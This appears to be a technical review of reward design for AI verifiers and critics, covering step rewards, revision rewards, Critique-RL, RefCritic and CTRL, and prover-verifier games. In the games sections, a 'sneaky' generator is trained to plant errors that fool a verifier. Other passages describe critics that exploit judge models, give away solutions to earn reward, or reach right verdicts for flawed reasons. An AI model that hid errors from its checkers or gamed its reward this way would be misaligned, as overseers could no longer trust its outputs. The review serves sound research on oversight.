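For a flawed proof, the step score is the share of correct steps that the verifier labels correct, multiplied by the share of incorrect steps that it labels incorrect. For a sound proof, the score is 1 if the verifier accepts every step and 0 otherwise.

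A verifier that approves everything gets no reward on flawed proofs. One that rejects every step gets no reward on sound proofs and usually only 0.3 on flawed ones. A single false alarm on a sound proof forfeits the whole reward, but false alarms on a flawed proof can reduce it much less. For example, if a 14-step proof has its first error in step 8, a verifier that objects from step 6 onward still gets 0.8.

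Uncertainty about where the error is also makes the verifier less likely to object. Suppose an objection to a flawed proof has an expected reward of 0.65 because the verifier may point to the wrong step. Objecting then has a higher expected reward than accepting only when the chance of a flaw is above 61%, compared with 50% for a simple reward of 1 for a right verdict.

### Does learning to solve teach a model to verify?

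GenRM became a better verifier when it also learned to write solutions. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested whether practice at solving problems would be enough on its own. They trained three copies of the same model for 500 updates each. The first was trained on LeanPRM, and the second was trained with the same reward on PRM800K, an older dataset in which people labelled the steps of mathematical solutions. The third practised solving problems and was rewarded for each correct final answer.

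They tested all three on five benchmarks. LeanPRM-Bench, which they built, has 100 correct and 100 incorrect proofs, and a verifier gets credit for a proof only if it labels every step correctly. Hard2Verify and IMO-GradingBench test verdicts on difficult proofs and use balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on correct proofs and accuracy on flawed ones. ProcessBench and PRMBench test whether a verifier finds the first wrong step.

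| Model | LeanPRM-Bench | Hard2Verify | ProcessBench | PRMBench | IMO-GradingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3-4B | 48.2 | 37.1 | 74.3 | 42.5 | 53.8 |
| Trained to solve problems | 48.3 | 33.6 | 71.2 | 41.5 | 52.4 |
| Trained on human step labels | 60.3 | 63.1 | 83.0 | 43.3 | 57.0 |
| Trained on LeanPRM | 74.7 | 72.8 | 74.9 | 47.4 | 66.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, prompted only | 78.3 | 86.0 | 84.7 | 48.6 | 85.4 |

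The solver improved from 30.0% to 47.5% on its own kind of problem but did not improve as a verifier. On the four outside benchmarks, its scores were slightly lower than the untrained model's, though some of these drops are small enough to be noise.

Training on LeanPRM gave better results than training on the human labels in PRM800K on four of the five benchmarks. The labels may not be the reason, because the datasets also contain different material. LeanPRM consists of proofs, whereas PRM800K has short solutions like those in ProcessBench, the one benchmark where the human labels did better. The researchers could have separated the two explanations by training on the same proofs with labels from an ordinary model judge, but they did not. The small verifier also remains far behind a large model on olympiad-level proofs. When choosing one of 16 attempts at such a problem, it picked a correct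 proof 35.9% of the time, compared with 32.4% for random choice.

The solver result doesn't hold in every case. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three older Qwen models either to solve problems or to judge their own answers, then had them judge another model's solutions. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, training to solve left accuracy at 46%, while training to judge raised it to 62%. For the 3-billion model, training to solve lowered accuracy from 60% to 55%. But for the 7-billion model, it raised accuracy from 64.5% to 68.8%, almost as much as training to judge, which raised it to 69.5%. Models trained only to judge also solved about as many problems as models trained to solve.

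One likely explanation is that Chen and colleagues labelled solutions by their final answers. A good solver can work out the answer and compare, without finding the mistake. That doesn't work for a proof, whose conclusion is known in advance. The results in *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) fit this explanation. Models with higher solving scores tended to be better at judging their own work from the final answer alone (a correlation of 0.63), but worse at judging it from the full reasoning (−0.53). These are correlations across a set of trained models, so they don't prove that solving practice causes the decline.

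### Sound proofs and the price of a caught error

The LeanPRM scores combine sound and flawed proofs, so they don't directly show how many false alarms the better verifier raised. Separate rates can be estimated for the verifier trained on human labels. It accepted about 79% of the proofs in IMO-GradingBench, although graders had marked only 30% as fully correct. Together with its balanced accuracy of 57%, this implies that it accepted roughly 89% of the correct proofs and 75% of the flawed ones, even though it wrote out its reasoning before every verdict.

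Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues don't report an acceptance rate for the LeanPRM verifier. Its balanced accuracy of about 66% could mean that it accepts 85% of correct proofs and catches 48% of flawed ones, or that it accepts 50% and catches 83%. If 5% of proofs were flawed, replacing the verifier trained on human labels with LeanPRM would add about three false alarms for each additional error caught in the first case, and about 13 in the second.

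One result suggests that the verifier becomes quicker to object as it trains. In a separate, longer training run, the number of ProcessBench solutions it flagged before the step that human annotators had marked rose from 158 after 532 updates to 379 after 1,332. The researchers think this is mainly because LeanPRM treats an unjustified step as an error even if it is true, while ProcessBench counts a missing justification only if it makes the solution invalid. They haven't checked the early flags to test this explanation.

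### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

When a verifier writes out its reasoning, people can at least see when the reasons are bad. In one of GenRM's published examples, a solution simplified √53 by writing it as √(49 + 4) and then as √49 + √4 = 9. GenRM correctly rejected the solution, but it marked the first step as wrong because "√53 is a prime number". That step is valid, and √53 is not a prime number. The mistake was splitting the root of a sum into a sum of roots, and GenRM rejected that step only because it followed from one it had already rejected. In another example, the solution confused a person's current age with his age twenty years ago. GenRM marked the confused steps as correct and only the conclusion as wrong.

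Such cases are common when the verdict is a two-way choice. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that models solving mathematics problems very rarely reached the right answer through invalid reasoning, because there are so many possible wrong answers. When models chose the better of two responses, their critique was often flawed even though their choice was right (26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet). The researchers counted a critique as sound if its main points resembled those of a human reviewer, so a few of the "flawed" critiques may have made a valid point that the reviewer left out.

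Reinforcement learning on verdicts can make a model's reasons worse. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, trained models to choose between two responses and compared their stated reasons with lists drawn from human experts. Before training, a model gave about 25% of the experts' reasons. After training that rewarded only correct choices, it gave 21%, and on creative writing the share fell from 24% to 17%. The share of its reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. A copy also rewarded for matching the experts' reasons chose almost equally well during training, so the decline in the first model's reasons could not be detected from the verdict reward.

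*OmniVerifier-C1* (2026) points out that many generative verifiers still end in a two-way decision. LeanPRM's step labels are harder to guess than a single two-way decision because an average proof in the dataset has about 14 steps. The reward still covers only the labels, and checking the explanation would require something more, such as the second model in DeepSeekMath-V2.

Writing out a check doesn't push a model towards finding flaws either. *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (2025) describes experiments with tiny models of 4 and 16 million parameters that multiplied numbers and checked their own steps. Reinforcement learning made them more accurate on hard problems of the kind they had trained on, but it also taught them an "optimistic bias", meaning that they rejected fewer correct steps but let more wrong ones through. Changing a few parameters in the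 output layer was enough to cause this shift.

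## Critics rewarded when their feedback leads to a correct revision

Developers can give a critic's critique to a generator, have the generator revise its answer, and reward the critic if the revised answer is right. Unlike a reward for the verdict, this reward depends on what the critique says about the error. A program checks the revision against unit tests or a known result, so nobody has to label critiques or mark where the errors are.

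One programming exercise was to check whether every odd position in a list holds an odd number. The generator's code also required an even number at every even position. The verdict "This code has a logic error" would be correct but would hardly help with the repair. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a critic that explained the mismatch and recommended checking only the odd positions. A generator given this feedback is much more likely to fix the code.

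### CTRL: running the revised program

In their method, CTRL, Xie and colleagues started both the critic and the generator from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder and trained only the critic. They used 18,820 programming problems with tests as training data. Each critique contained an analysis, suggestions and a verdict, and the critic's prompt included an instruction not to write the solution.

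The first stage was supervised fine-tuning. The researchers ran each program in a sandbox, an isolated environment for executing code, and turned the outcome into a hint. If the program passed every test, the hint was to praise it briefly, and if it failed every test, the hint was to start over. Otherwise, the hint contained the error message, or a failing input with the expected and actual outputs. The model wrote a critique given the hint, and the researchers then fine-tuned it to write the same critique without the hint.

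The second stage was reinforcement learning with GRPO. The critic wrote eight critiques of the same program, and the generator revised the program once for each. A critique received a reward of 1 if the revision passed all tests and 0 otherwise. The researchers had first tried PPO, which relies on a second network to predict rewards, but the predictions were too unstable.

These are the results on CodeContests, a set of programming competition problems. All figures are percentages of all problems.

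| Critic | Solved after revision | Wrong programs fixed | Correct programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.88 | – | – |
| Untrained | 8.36 | 2.30 | 1.82 |
| After fine-tuning | 8.36 | 3.52 | 3.03 |
| After reinforcement learning | 11.76 | 4.73 | 0.85 |
| The same, five rounds of revision | 16.24 | 9.21 | 0.85 |

The generator initially solved 7.88% of the problems. Feedback from the fine-tuned critic led it to break 38% of its correct programs, which fell to 11% after the critic was trained with reinforcement learning. With CTRL's critic, which could not see the test results, the generator solved 11.76% of the problems, the same share as with an untrained critic that could see them.

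The published scores for the critics' verdicts allow a rough estimate of false alarms, assuming that the verdict test used the same mix of programs and that the published table swaps the labels for passing and failing programs. The scores don't fit that mix otherwise. On these assumptions, the untrained critic objected to 81% of wrong programs and 34% of correct ones. Fine-tuning raised these figures to 96% and 63%, and reinforcement learning lowered them to 90% and 37%. The revision reward therefore mainly reduced the fine-tuned critic's objections to correct code. But if only 5% of programs were wrong, almost nine in ten objections from the critic trained with reinforcement learning would still be false alarms.

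The critic also helped a stronger generator, GPT-4o. With one critique per program, GPT-4o's score on CodeContests rose from 20.6% to 23.0%. On LiveCodeBench, a set of more recent problems, its score rose from 32.3% to 33.4%, less than the 35.4% it reached with critiques from the untrained Qwen2.5-Coder.

One of the published critiques contains a false alarm that this reward would probably not penalize. The task was to count the substrings of a binary string that contain at most *k* zeros or at most *k* ones. The generator's program counted the two groups separately and added the totals, so it counted some substrings twice. The critic vaguely mentioned a problem with the overlap, but also falsely claimed that the program skips some substrings. It recommended checking every substring one by one. A generator that follows this advice will write a correct program, and the critique will earn the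 full reward despite the false claim.

CTRL's critic seems to have encouraged more extensive rewriting. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity between original and revised programs averaged 0.31 with CTRL's critic and 0.48 when the untrained model critiqued its own code. On LiveCodeBench, 16.6% of the revised programs ran out of time, compared with 10.5% of the originals.

### How a revision reward can favor approving or objecting

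Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, tested three revision rewards with a 3-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, the set of grade-school word problems:

- **Correct revision:** 1 if the revised answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
- **Improvement:** the score of the revised answer minus the score of the original. Fixing a wrong answer earns 1, breaking a right one earns −1, and no change earns 0.
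- **Correction:** 1 for fixing a wrong answer, 0.2 for keeping a right answer right, and 0 whenever the revised answer is wrong.

None of these rewards taught the critic to tell right answers from wrong ones. The first two made the critic too cautious, so the generator broke fewer right answers but didn't fix many more wrong ones. The correction reward made the critic too aggressive, so the generator fixed more wrong answers but kept breaking right ones. In each case, the critic's verdicts improved on one kind of answer and got worse on the other.

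An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the generator keeps its answer whenever the critic approves. When the critic objects, the generator fixes 20% of its wrong answers, and 70% of its right answers stay right. The last three columns give the average reward.

| Answer | Critique | Right after revision | Correct revision | Improvement | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Approves | 100% | 1.0 | 0 | 0.20 |
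| Right | Objects | 70% | 0.7 | −0.3 | 0.14 |
| Wrong | Approves | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Objects | 20% | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.20 |

A critic that could always tell right answers from wrong ones would do best under all three rewards, but early in training the critic can barely do so. Suppose 34% of the answers are wrong, about the share for the generator that Xi and colleagues used. Under the correct-revision reward, approving everything earns more on average than objecting to everything (0.66 versus 0.53). Under the correction reward, approving everything earns less (0.13 versus 0.16).

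The improvement reward has the same effect as the correct-revision reward because it differs only in subtracting the original answer's score, which the critique can't change. This explains why both made the critic cautious.

The critic's incentive to object depends on the generator as well as the reward formula. In the example, the correct-revision reward makes objecting worthwhile only if the chance that the answer is wrong exceeds 60%. If the generator kept 95% of its right answers despite an objection, the threshold would fall to 20%, because a false alarm would rarely do harm. Xi and colleagues had fine-tuned their generator to follow critiques faithfully, so needless objections were probably harmful. *ReCrit* (2026) takes the opposite approach, training the answering model with different rewards for repairing a wrong answer and for abandoning a right one under criticism. A generator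 that resists mistaken criticism is useful, but a critic trained with it would have less reason to avoid false alarms.

### Critique-RL: verdicts first, revisions second

Xi and colleagues' solution has two stages. In the first, the critic receives a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. In the second, it receives a reward when its feedback leads to a correct revision, a smaller reward for a correct verdict, and a penalty for drifting from the first-stage critic. When the second stage begins, the critic can already tell many right answers from wrong ones.

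The researchers compared this with their own version of CTRL's method, which rewards only the revision. These are the results for a 7-billion-parameter generator and critic. AQuA contains multiple-choice algebra questions.

| Benchmark | Answers right, no critic | After revision, CTRL's method | After revision, Critique-RL | Verdicts right, CTRL's method | Verdicts right, Critique-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
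| MATH | 45.7% | 53.9% | 58.4% | 71.4% | 85.2% |
| GSM8K | 75.7% | 81.4% | 87.7% | 83.4% | 90.4% |
| AQuA | 63.4% | 65.0% | 65.8% | 71.7% | 78.1% |

The order of the stages matters less than one might expect from these gains. With the 3-billion-parameter model on MATH, the full method reached 48.6%, compared with 47.6% without the first stage and 47.3% without the verdict reward and the penalty in the second stage.

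Critique-RL's critic was much worse at judging answers to unfamiliar questions. It correctly judged 89.2% of a 72-billion-parameter generator's answers to familiar competition problems, but only 46.6% of the generator's answers to TheoremQA, whose questions on mathematics, physics, engineering and finance were not in the training data. The generator answered 21.4% of the TheoremQA questions correctly, so rejecting every answer would have scored 78.6%. Critique-RL's critic must therefore have endorsed between 41% and 68% of the wrong answers. The critic trained with CTRL's method judged 21.1% of these TheoremQA answers correctly, about what it would have scored by approving all of them.

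### RefCritic: no reward for a needless objection

Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *RefCritic*, found that a critic can get better at judging answers while its feedback does little to correct them. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on about 10,000 critiques, after discarding those with wrong verdicts. The model's accuracy in judging answers to problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, rose from 51.8% to 80.6%, but its feedback raised the share of right answers only from 14.4% to 15.0%. The 80.6% is also less impressive than it looks, because so few answers were right that rejecting every one would have scored about 86%.

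They then used reinforcement learning with two rewards. The critic earns 1 for a correct verdict. If it correctly rejects a wrong answer, the generator writes eight revisions, and the critic also earns the share of them that are right:

reward = 1 if the verdict is right + share of right revisions if the critic correctly rejects a wrong answer

A critic therefore earns 1 for approving a right answer, between 1 and 2 for rejecting a wrong one, and nothing for a wrong verdict. A false alarm earns nothing even if the generator ignores it, whereas the correct-revision reward would credit the critic in that case. Still, only objections can earn more than 1, so an uncertain critic has some reason to object. If 20% of revisions succeed, objecting has the higher expected reward once the chance of an error exceeds about 45%.

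Eight critiques with eight revisions each make 64 revisions per answer. To save compute, the researchers rewarded the critic only for its verdicts during the first 600 training steps, then added the revision reward for the last 300. The resulting critic raised Qwen2.5-14B's share of correct answers on AIME 2025 from 14.4% to 21.2%. A second critic raised the share from 49.1% to 56.3% for a same-sized distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering.

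Most of the first gain came from training on verdicts. When Tang and colleagues continued to reward only verdicts in the last stage, the Qwen generator still reached 19.6%, so the revision reward added 1.6 points. For the DeepSeek model, the last stage added 1.2 points on AIME 2025 and slightly lowered the scores on AIME 2024 and a set of olympiad problems.

Both critics also got better at finding the first wrong step, although their training included no step labels. With training, the Qwen critic's average score on ProcessBench rose from 49.7 to 68.0, and the DeepSeek critic's rose from 68.8 to 77.1. The score combines how often a critic finds the first wrong step in flawed solutions with how often it accepts sound ones, so objecting to everything would not raise it. These results are for the finished critics and don't separate the effects of the two rewards.

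During reinforcement learning, the Qwen critic's average output grew from about 500 tokens to 3,500, and the DeepSeek critic's from 3,000 to 8,000. Tang and colleagues think the longer critiques are more detailed, which makes it possible to find individual wrong steps. The ProcessBench scores support this, although the reward doesn't penalize a critic for adding invented complaints about an answer that is wrong.

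### How much of the improvement comes from the critique

A revision reward penalizes useless complaints because they rarely lead to a right answer. But a strong generator may find the right answer just because it gets a second attempt. Xi and colleagues also tested their critics on TheoremQA with a smaller distilled DeepSeek-R1 model as the generator. With the critic trained by CTRL's method, the generator's share of right answers rose from 21.6% to 29.0%, even though only 21.3% of the critic's verdicts were right. A critic that approved every answer would have scored about the same, so most of the gain probably came from the second attempt. Critique-RL's critic gave the right verdict on 51.1% of the answers, but the generator's score with it was only slightly higher, at 30.4%.

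*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) compared different kinds of feedback on writing tasks by having one model use each kind to revise the same drafts. The drafts averaged 72.3 points before revision.

| Feedback | Points gained |
|---|---|
| None | 0.97 |
| A generic critique | 1.01 |
| A trained critic's critique of a different draft | 0.55 |
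| A critic rewarded for better revisions | 2.11 |
| A critic rewarded for improvements its advice caused | 2.78 |

Without any critique, the generator achieved almost half the gain it made with the critic rewarded for better revisions. For the critic in the last row, a judge model read the task, draft, critique and revision, then scored whether the critique named a real weakness, whether the generator acted on it, and whether that aspect of the text improved.

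GRPO removes part of the problem, because every critique in a group benefits equally from the generator's ability to improve on its own, but luck still affects which critiques are rewarded. Suppose a generator succeeds 60% of the time with a bad critique and 70% with a good one. If each critique gets one revision and exactly one of the two revisions succeeds, the bad critique gets the higher reward 39% of the time. Averaging over several revisions, as RefCritic does, reduces this noise but takes more compute.

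A weak generator causes the opposite problem. If it succeeds only 3% of the time even with a good critique, a group of eight good critiques will earn no reward 78% of the time, and the critic will learn nothing from that group. Kim and colleagues found that larger generators improved more than smaller ones when they read the same critiques. Larger critics wrote critiques that a judge model rated more highly, but these critiques improved the same generator's results only a little more.

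Some developers therefore don't rely on the outcome. Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Steer, Don't Solve*, trained critics to advise coding agents, which are models that carry out programming tasks over many steps. They used a judge model to select critiques that were correct and clear, rather than filtering by whether the agent completed the task, which depends more on the agent than on the critic. The trained critics raised six agents' resolution rates on software issues by 5.6 to 16 percentage points. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) combines the two approaches by keeping a critique only if the revised answer is right and the critique is relevant and useful. Yang, Wang and colleagues, whose critic had learned to exploit its own wrong answers, corrected the verdict reward according to the quality of the revised answer. This improved both the critiques and the model's own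 answers.

In another controlled comparison, from *No More Stale Feedback* (2026), agents that retried a task with a critic's feedback improved more than agents that retried without it on the same compute budget.

Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page*, tested the ideas behind Critique-RL on web pages. They trained one model to write pages, critique them and revise them, using browser tests to check which requirements each page met. They compared four rewards for the critic on two benchmarks:

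| Critic's reward | WebRise | WebGen-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts on each requirement | 40.5 | 33.2 |
| Better revisions | 38.0 | 34.6 |
| Both from the start | 39.5 | 33.2 |
| Verdicts first, then both | 41.5 | 38.9 |

The staged reward did best on both benchmarks, as Xi and colleagues would have predicted. A version trained to revise without any critique scored 40.0 on WebRise but only 26.7 on WebGen-Bench, so the critique added little on WebRise and a lot on WebGen-Bench. Critique-RL itself scored 28.5 on WebGen-Bench, below the 31.1 that the untrained model scored by critiquing and revising its own pages. The staged reward may therefore depend on details of the task, or on training the generator along with the critic.

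### Good advice without finding the error

A recent experiment seems to contradict the finding that revision rewards alone are inadequate. *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (Polezhaev, Liskavets et al., 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter critic to advise an agent partway through a task, and rewarded the critic only if the agent eventually succeeded. On questions that require combining facts from several passages, the agent's success rate rose from 21.6% to 46.9%. The same critic raised the success rate of Kimi K3, a model it was not trained with, from 38.6% to 51.0%. Results were less consistent on new tasks, and one of the critics lowered another agent's success rate on web-search questions from 48.8% to 44.5%.

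In the tests, the agent chose when to ask for help, and the critic could succeed by suggesting a useful next step, without identifying any error or deciding whether a finished answer was right. The experiment therefore shows that a critic can learn from outcomes to give good advice, which is a different skill from resisting a confident wrong answer.

Polezhaev and colleagues also warn that on short tasks a critic may learn to solve the problem itself and tell the generator to copy the solution, which would earn the full revision reward without any criticism. CTRL's prompt forbids direct solutions, and Tang and colleagues removed from their fine-tuning data critiques that risked giving away the solution, but neither method's reward penalizes a critic that starts giving solutions later.

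All these rewards also need a way to score the revised answer. For work without tests or an answer key, such as open-ended writing, developers have to use another model as the judge, and the critic may learn to exploit that judge's mistakes. Kim and colleagues checked their judge by having Claude Opus 4.8 rescore 800 of the revisions. Excluding ties, the two models agreed 77.9% of the time on which of two critiques of the same draft was better.

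## Games between a generator that hides errors and a critic that looks for them

A critic learns little from errors it already catches. For CriticGPT, contractors planted bugs that an existing critic sometimes missed, but this is slow, and the bugs become easy as the critic improves. Several research groups have replaced the contractors with a generator model. They reward the generator for wrong answers that the critic misses, and reward the critic for catching wrong answers. Once the critic reliably catches one kind of error, the generator has to find another kind to earn its reward, so the training examples should get harder as the critic improves.

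The game works only if something other than the critic establishes which answers are wrong. Otherwise the generator can earn its reward by writing a correct answer, which the critic rightly accepts. Training also has to include correct answers, or the critic can win every game by always objecting.

### A large generator and a small verifier

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI set up such a game with whole solutions to grade-school mathematics problems. Their main goal was to make a large model's solutions easier for people to check. They trained this model, the prover, to write solutions that a much smaller verifier could check, then tested whether people found them easier to check too.

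The researchers wanted the game to produce two properties, completeness and soundness. Completeness means the helpful generator writes correct solutions and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means the verifier rejects every wrong solution a generator of the same kind could write. Real models cannot fully achieve either, so the researchers looked for approximate versions.

Both models came from the GPT-4 family, but the verifier had used only about a thousandth of the generator's pretraining compute. A single generator played two roles, depending on its prompt. In the helpful role it had to solve the problem correctly, and in the sneaky role it had to include a subtle flaw that changed the answer. A program compared the final answer with an answer key. Each round of training had two phases:

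1. The researchers trained the verifier to give correct solutions higher scores than wrong solutions to the same problem. The solutions came from the original generator and those of all earlier rounds, with equal numbers of correct and wrong ones.
2. They trained the generator with PPO to write solutions that scored highly and also fitted its role.

Both models started each round from their original weights, so only the verifier's training data changed from round to round. Writing *v* for the difference between a solution's score and the average score in its batch, the generator's reward was:

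reward = *v* if *v* > 0 and the solution fits the role; −*v* if *v* > 0 and it does not; −1 if *v* ≤ 0

A sneaky solution that scored 1.5 above average therefore earned 1.5 if its answer was wrong and −1.5 if it was right. A solution that scored below average earned −1 in either case.

The researchers also tried a reward that prioritised the generator's assigned role, giving a flat −2 to any solution that didn't fit it. This worked worse. The sneaky generator soon wrote mostly wrong solutions, but in a different style from the helpful generator. A very small classifier could tell their solutions apart throughout training, so the verifier could probably get high accuracy by recognising the style instead of looking for errors. Under the main reward, the same kind of classifier was close to chance accuracy by the last round.

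### What the verifier and the human checkers gained

To test the verifiers, Kirchner and colleagues trained new generators solely to fool them, using three different rewards. Verifiers from later rounds generally took more training to fool. When the verifier had a hundredth of the generator's compute, none of the three attacks succeeded within 8,000 training steps against verifiers from after the first round. When it had a thousandth, two of the attacks kept succeeding until round 4.

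These results are encouraging because two of the attacks used rewards that the verifier had not faced in training. But an attack that rewarded wrong answers counted as successful only if its wrong solutions scored as highly on average as the helpful generator's correct ones, so a verifier can pass this test and still endorse some wrong solutions. Like GenRM's best-of-N results, these tests depend only on relative scores, so they don't show how many false alarms the verifier would raise.

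When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the generator's compute, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated into filler. A verifier as large as the generator didn't become more robust from round to round. The researchers suspect that a generator can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it, although they could not rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause.

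The sneaky solutions became subtler in later rounds. In one problem from OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. In round 1, the sneaky generator correctly worked out that Shawna is 9, then wrote that 5 × 9 is 36. In round 3, it multiplied Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3 and did the remaining arithmetic correctly, which made the father 75. When GPT-4 rated short portions of the solutions, the average rating rose over the rounds while the lowest stayed very low, so the flaws were taking up less of each solution.

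The researchers then collected about 16,000 judgements from contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge each solution. Training the generator only for correct answers had made its solutions hard to follow, and according to OpenAI, people made nearly twice as many errors when judging them as when judging less optimised solutions. The helpful generator's solutions became easier to judge over the rounds, until they were as easy as the original model's. However, the game achieved only about half of the accuracy improvement that came from training for correct answers alone. The researchers call this loss a legibility tax.

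In a pilot study with ten contractors, people also got worse at judging the sneaky solutions as the rounds progressed. Errors that fool a small verifier may therefore also fool people, but the study was small, and the contractors saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue could explain the decline. Still, Kirchner and colleagues suggest using the sneaky generator to plant errors for training critics.

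### Separating the solution from the explanation

The lost accuracy may come from requiring the generator to find the answer and explain it in a checkable form at the same time. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) divides the work between two models. A solver trained only for correct answers writes a solution, and a translator then rewrites it so that a small verifier can check it. The translator has a faithful role, in which it must keep the solver's answer, and a sneaky role, in which it receives the correct answer and must argue for a different one.

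Kim and Lee used Llama-2-7B for the solver and translator and a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier. On grade-school problems, the solver got 57.0% right and the faithful translator 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for the generator in their own version of the ordinary game. The translator's accuracy is unsurprising, since it is given the solver's final answer and instructed to end with it. The 22.3% may also exaggerate how much accuracy is lost by making solutions easier to check. In the ordinary game, the generator had to write its explanation without reasoning first, which Kim and Lee say could be another main cause of the loss.

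They also prove a theorem about the game's equilibrium. The verifier commits to a scoring rule first, and the translators then respond as well as they can. An equilibrium is a state in which none of them can do better by changing. Kim and Lee show that in any equilibrium:

- the faithful translator always keeps the solver's answer
- the verifier fully accepts the faithful translator's solution whenever its answer is correct
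- the verifier gives a score of zero to every solution with a wrong answer

The last property holds because a perfect verifier would make no errors, so a verifier that moves first will choose a rule that leads to none. If that rule gave any wrong solution a positive score, the sneaky translator would switch to that solution and earn more, and the verifier would make an error.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the solver is right or that training will reach an equilibrium. When the solver is wrong, the faithful translator presents the wrong answer and the verifier rejects it. The proof also assumes that a perfect verifier is among those training could produce, which may not be true if the verifier is a small model.

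More importantly for critics, "correct" refers only to the final answer. A verifier that worked out every answer itself would meet the conditions even if the translator wrote no explanation. One of Kim and Lee's published examples comes close to this. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the question asks for the total. After eight rounds, the faithful translator calculated today's number as 126 and then answered 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator made the same calculation and answered 126. The explanations are almost identical, so the verifier has to detect for itself that a step is missing. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

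### Planting one wrong step at a time

*SPC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) moved the game from whole solutions to single steps. A sneaky generator rewrites a correct step to include an error. The critic reads the problem, the solution so far and its latest step, then writes a short critique that ends in a verdict on that step.

Both models started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The researchers first fine-tuned them on PRM800K, the dataset of solutions with human-labelled steps, adding text written by GPT-4 and other models on how to plant an error or criticise one. The game itself needs no human labels, but this initial training used them.

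The hard part is to establish automatically that an altered step is wrong. Chen and colleagues did this by testing its consequences:

1. A solver model writes a solution that reaches the correct answer, and a program picks one of its steps at random.
2. The sneaky generator chooses one of five types of error, such as a miscalculation or a misread condition, and rewrites the step.
3. The solver completes the solution several times from the original step and several times from the altered one.
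4. The altered step enters the game only if the solver succeeds at least 75% of the time from the original step and never from the altered one.

This avoids relying on another model's opinion, and it selects errors that mislead a solver. But it doesn't check whether the step is false. A true statement that misleads the solver can pass, and a real error that the solver notices and corrects will fail. Even if the solver would recover from an altered step 20% of the time, four attempts would all fail by chance in 41% of cases.

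The critic earns 1 for catching a planted error and −1 for accepting it, and the generator earns the opposite. The generator also gets −1 if its step fails the test above. With this penalty, the share of altered steps that passed the test rose from 21.5% before the game began to 33.6% after two rounds. Without it, only 12.1% passed.

The critic also trained on sound steps from correct solutions, so it would lose reward by objecting to everything. But its reward depended only on its verdict, not on the reason it gave.

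Chen and colleagues tested the critic on three sets of human-labelled steps, each with equal numbers of correct and incorrect steps. The ProcessBench figures are not comparable with those in earlier sections, where the model had to find the first wrong step in a complete solution.

| Model | ProcessBench, average | PRM800K, sound steps accepted | PRM800K, wrong steps caught | DeltaBench, sound steps accepted | DeltaBench, wrong steps caught |
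|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd, a step scorer | 62.1% | 55.2% | 44.8% | 7.7% | 98.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K, a step scorer | 69.7% | 74.4% | 72.8% | 90.1% | 26.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, prompted only | 62.8% | 24.1% | 81.6% | 21.8% | 74.7% |
| GPT-4o, prompted only | 70.1% | 70.3% | 66.6% | 42.0% | 57.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled to 7B, prompted only | 75.2% | 67.3% | 75.5% | 54.9% | 46.9% |
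| SPC before the game | 70.8% | 67.8% | 74.2% | 45.9% | 64.0% |
| SPC after round 1 | 76.8% | 59.4% | 86.1% | 68.4% | 49.3% |
| SPC after round 2 | 77.7% | 74.8% | 76.9% | 68.2% | 52.8% |

On ProcessBench, which contains solutions from twelve models, the game raised accuracy from 70.8% to 77.7%. Accuracy rose by 6 to 9 points on each of the benchmark's four problem sources, which range from grade-school exercises to olympiad questions.

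The PRM800K results are less steady. In round 1, the critic caught many more wrong steps but also rejected more sound ones. It raised about 0.7 extra false alarms for each extra error it caught on a balanced test, which would rise to about 13 if only 5% of steps were wrong. By the end of round 2, the critic was better than the original at both catching wrong steps and accepting sound ones, although most of the improvement was in accepting sound steps.

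### The round that made the critic worse

The first attempt at round 2 failed. The researchers matched the round-1 generator against the round-1 critic, the natural next step in the game, and added the results to the earlier training data. The generator won only 13.2% of these games. A critic trained on this data fell from 76.8% to 72.0% on ProcessBench, almost back to its starting score.

Chen and colleagues think the critic may have overfitted because the games were too one-sided to teach it anything new. This is plausible given how they built the training data. For each planted error, they sampled four critiques and looked for pairs with one right and one wrong. If each critique independently had an 86.8% chance of catching the error, all four would be right for 57% of the errors, and those errors would provide no pairs.

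Their solution was to match the round-1 generator against the original critic, which it fooled 32.5% of the time. They then retrained the original critic on the data from both rounds, and its accuracy rose to 77.7%. This suggests that the opponents need to be fairly evenly matched, but the game never really escalated. The final critic trained on errors selected for fooling the original critic, and 6.0 of the 6.9 points it gained came from the first round. The round-2 generator fooled the original critic 30.3% of the time, no more often than the round-1 generator did.

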